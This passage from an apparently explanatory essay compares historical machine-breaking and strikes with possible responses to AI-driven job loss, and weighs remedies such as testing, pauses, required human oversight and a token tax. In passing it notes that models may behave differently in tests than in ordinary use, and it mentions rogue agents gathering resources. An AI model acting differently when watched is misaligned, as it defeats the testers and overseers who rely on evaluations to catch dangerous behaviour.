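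The Luddites won some concessions. Nottingham employers agreed to restore the old rates of pay in March 1811, which kept the peace for a while. Around Leeds, within a fortnight, attackers had destroyed most of the shearing frames that weren't in the largest mills or frightened the owners into disabling them. But Griffin concludes that direct action couldn't undermine the heavily mechanized factories. Earlier protests had sometimes delayed mechanization for longer. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 prevented the widespread use of spinning jennies, machines that spin several threads at once, until the late 1780s.

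### The Swing riots

The next great wave of machine-breaking began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across much of rural England. Farm labourers signed some of their threatening letters "Swing", and the movement took that name. Their main target was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. The rioters also demanded higher wages, more generous poor relief and lower tithes, the payments that farmers owed to the Church.

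How labourers interpreted events mattered here, much as Jedlička would expect. The first machine-breakers to come to trial could have been transported for seven years, but the magistrates gave them four days in gaol. Labourers elsewhere took the sentence as a sign that the men had been right, and the protests spread.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes and found riots in 26.1 per cent of those with threshing machines and 13.6 per cent of those without. Parishes with machines could have had more riots for other reasons, so the two economists also compared parishes by soil. Farmers grew more wheat on lighter soils, and wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably. Parishes with lighter soils had more machines and more riots in 1830, although they had not been more rebellious before. This is fairly good evidence that the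 machines caused some of the unrest.

The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, though Caprettini and Voth consider this comparison only suggestive. If AI replaced people in many occupations at once, few of them would have other jobs to go to, so resistance might be stronger than it was among weavers or telephone operators.

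Resistance can come very late, though. Griffin notes that farmers in West Sussex had used threshing machines for nearly forty years before labourers attacked them during the Swing riots. Scarce work and low wages had made the machines much harder to bear. People may put up with a technology for decades before they resist it, and by then it could be too late to reverse a change like the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

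The government sent troops and set up special courts. Across all the counties, courts sent 644 people to prison and transported 505 to what is now Tasmania, and the authorities executed 19. Even so, the rioters achieved more than the Luddites, although many farmers soon reversed the wage rises they had granted. In many districts, threshing machines did not return to general use until the early 1840s. An earlier draft of Caprettini and Voth's paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas with riots. The main text of the published article leaves this result out, so it deserves less weight.

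The riots may also have helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, find that political violence affected the 1831 general election, which produced the Parliament that passed the Act. A later version of the study counts the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. But *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines a March 1831 vote on reform and finds that rural violence did not influence members of Parliament, while urban violence had some influence and peaceful campaigning played an important part. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

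When farmers gave up their threshing machines, the rioting labourers could go back to threshing by hand because they still knew how. A protest against automated claims assessment could not restore the old system so easily if hardly anybody could still assess a claim.

### What a strike depends on

Workers have put pressure on employers by breaking machines, and they can also do so by striking. Suppose the 200 assessors cost the insurer £10 million a year, or about £190,000 a week, and they demand a £2 million retraining fund. If they all strike, the insurer saves their wages but loses £1 million a week in business and penalties, a net loss of about £810,000 a week. Paying for the fund is therefore cheaper than a strike of more than two and a half weeks.

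Suppose an AI system handles 95 per cent of the claims and only ten assessors remain. If they strike for the same fund, to help their former colleagues, the insurer loses £50,000 a week and saves about £10,000 in wages. The strike would take almost a year to cost the insurer more than the fund. The ten would have much more power if the system could not work without them, for example because a law required one of them to approve every large payment. Workers who expect a machine to replace them should usually bargain early, while their employer still needs them.

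Hollywood's writers pushed back in 2023, when studios could not have replaced them with AI. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days. Under the settlement, studios may not treat AI output as a writer's work or use it as source material to reduce a writer's credit. They can't require writers to use AI, and they must disclose when any material they give a writer comes from AI. The settlement also set a minimum number of writers for many television series.

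The settlement shows that workers can win limits on AI without stopping it. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees, and the guild and the studios left open whether companies may train AI on writers' scripts. The contract lasted only about three years, so writers have to defend the limits in each new negotiation. A strike will put less pressure on the studios if AI can by then write scripts that audiences like.

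### Voting and protest without a job

People don't need a job to vote, so they could keep the vote after losing the power to strike. Duvenaud told Wiblin in 2025 that he doubted voting would help much. He expects politicians to win elections by promising that AI will never take people's jobs, and then to find that they have no workable way to slow automation. Voters would choose someone tougher next time, with the same result.

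He is probably too pessimistic about work that has to happen locally. A government that required human assessors for every large claim on a house in its territory would impose the cost on all insurers there, just as aviation regulators make every airline pay for pilot training. Programmers and translators would be much harder to protect, because customers could buy the work from abroad.

If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job, they would have plenty of time to block roads, and AI could help them organise. Duvenaud thinks that a state could not survive this if it tolerated protest as much as democracies do now, so it would restrict people's freedom. It would also have less reason to let them move around freely, since they would no longer have to get to work. If people pushed back, they could therefore lose some of the political power they had left. Governments can also respond to unrest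 with concessions, but the British governments of 1812 and 1830 relied on repression even though they still needed the workers they were punishing.

### The political response so far

AI became an issue in the American congressional elections of November 2026. Groups backed by the AI industry and groups favouring stricter safety rules both campaigned, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress. A new law would still normally need the signature of President Trump, who has generally opposed strict regulation of AI. Workers have also resisted job losses through strikes and union negotiations, such as those by Hollywood writers. Jedlička thinks current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI but could grow.

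Fear of losing control over AI has prompted other kinds of pushback, some of it from inside the industry. In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to let staff raise concerns about AI's risks without fear of retaliation. Jedlička also mentions hunger strikers who want to halt the development of the most advanced systems, and people who try to sabotage models by corrupting their training data.

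People who fear for their jobs want work, income or a share of the profits, while those who fear rogue AI want tests and slower development. A government could satisfy either group and do almost nothing for the other. The groups can still help each other, since a voter angry about losing a job may support a candidate who mainly wants safety tests.

Both groups are reacting to things that people can see or easily imagine. It is much harder to notice that a government relies less on taxes from wages, or that ministers no longer understand the advice they approve. These responses support Jedlička's point that people will not simply stand by, but they are weaker evidence that people would notice a gradual loss of influence if their bills were low and public services kept improving.

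### Which remedies address which danger

The main proposals for dealing with these dangers have very different effects:

| Remedy | Effect on rogue agents | Effect on displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Can reveal dangerous behaviour | None, since an obedient model passes |
| Pausing development | Gives researchers time to make systems safer | Delays more capable substitutes, but firms keep using the existing ones |
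| Measuring human influence | Little, though it may show where AI acts unsupervised | Can reveal a loss of influence, but can't prevent it |
| Requiring people to make important decisions | Helps if they can recognise a bad decision | Preserves some jobs and influence |
| Taxing the use of AI | Little | Raises money and may slow replacement |

Testing takes time and requires companies to give outsiders access to their models. It can fail because a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, or because the testers lack important information, as METR did when it judged the risk from Opus 4.6.

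A pause has a bigger drawback, because people wait longer for whatever benefits the next systems would bring. It also achieves little if only one company stops, because its competitors can carry on. A general pause would need an agreement that competitors could check and enforce. It would help displaced workers only if governments used the time to prepare for them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have. Governments could record AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They could also estimate how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and how much of popular culture people still create. In politics, they could track how complicated laws have become and how much courts and security forces rely on AI.

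Collecting these figures would be fairly cheap, but firms would have to disclose decisions they now keep private. Nobody knows what level would be dangerous, and Kulveit and colleagues list this as a question for research. The figures could also mislead. An assessor who has to approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, yet the insurer could report that a person had made all 400.

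They also propose limits on what AI may do, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI owning assets. These would preserve some human influence and make it harder for a rogue agent to gather resources. But firms give up money and speed by keeping people involved, and the more they give up, the more they gain by evading the rules. If some countries adopt limits and others don't, the strongest economies could be those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

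### Taxing the use of AI

*Position* proposes a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and produce. AI companies often charge customers by the token, and the tax would add a percentage to that charge. The government of the country where the customer lives would receive the money, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too, and a company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres.

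However, the proposal taxes only final consumption and exempts AI that one business buys from another. The exemption is meant to avoid discouraging investment, but it would cover the AI that an insurer buys to settle claims. The tax would therefore not discourage the insurer from replacing its assessors, even though the paper presents taxes on automation as a way to remove the incentive to choose AI over people.

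Removing the exemption would change little if the tax rate were modest. If the AI system costs £2 million a year and the assessors cost £10 million, a 10 per cent tax adds only £200,000 to the system's annual cost. The rate would have to reach 400 per cent before the assessors were as cheap as the AI, and a tax that high would discourage many harmless uses. At realistic rates, a token tax mainly raises money for people who have already lost their jobs.

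Companies may pass the tax on to customers, and some people who could barely afford AI would stop using it. Economists use the term "deadweight loss" for the benefit lost when a tax prevents worthwhile purchases. *Position* recommends that economists simulate these effects before governments set a rate. It also suggests exempting smaller AI companies and introducing the tax gradually.

Enforcement is another weakness. An AI company could report fewer tokens than it sold, so the proposal would make the cloud companies that run the models check the count. If that failed, the AI company would pay a standard amount for each type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. *Position* acknowledges that only these inspections, the most intrusive method, would work at present. A firm could also escape the tax by running a freely available model on its own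 computers, where no cloud company would count the tokens.

Powerful countries might block the tax as well. When European countries taxed digital services, most of the large companies affected were American, and the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs. *Position* suggests that several countries act together, since they would be harder to threaten than one. It also sensibly recommends that governments pass the law before AI makes them less dependent on their citizens.

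Even if the tax worked perfectly, the former assessors would depend on the state for their income, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. Duvenaud adds that people who share a fixed budget may become rivals, like baby birds in a nest, where food for one means less for the others. Each group would have a reason to argue that other groups' ways of life deserved less support.

Governments could reduce this danger by paying every citizen the same amount and making it hard for officials to cut off any individual. The payments would still depend on courts that could overrule the government, and on the government obeying their rulings. But most displaced workers would be worse off without any payment, so the warning is a reason to protect people's votes and legal rights along with their incomes.
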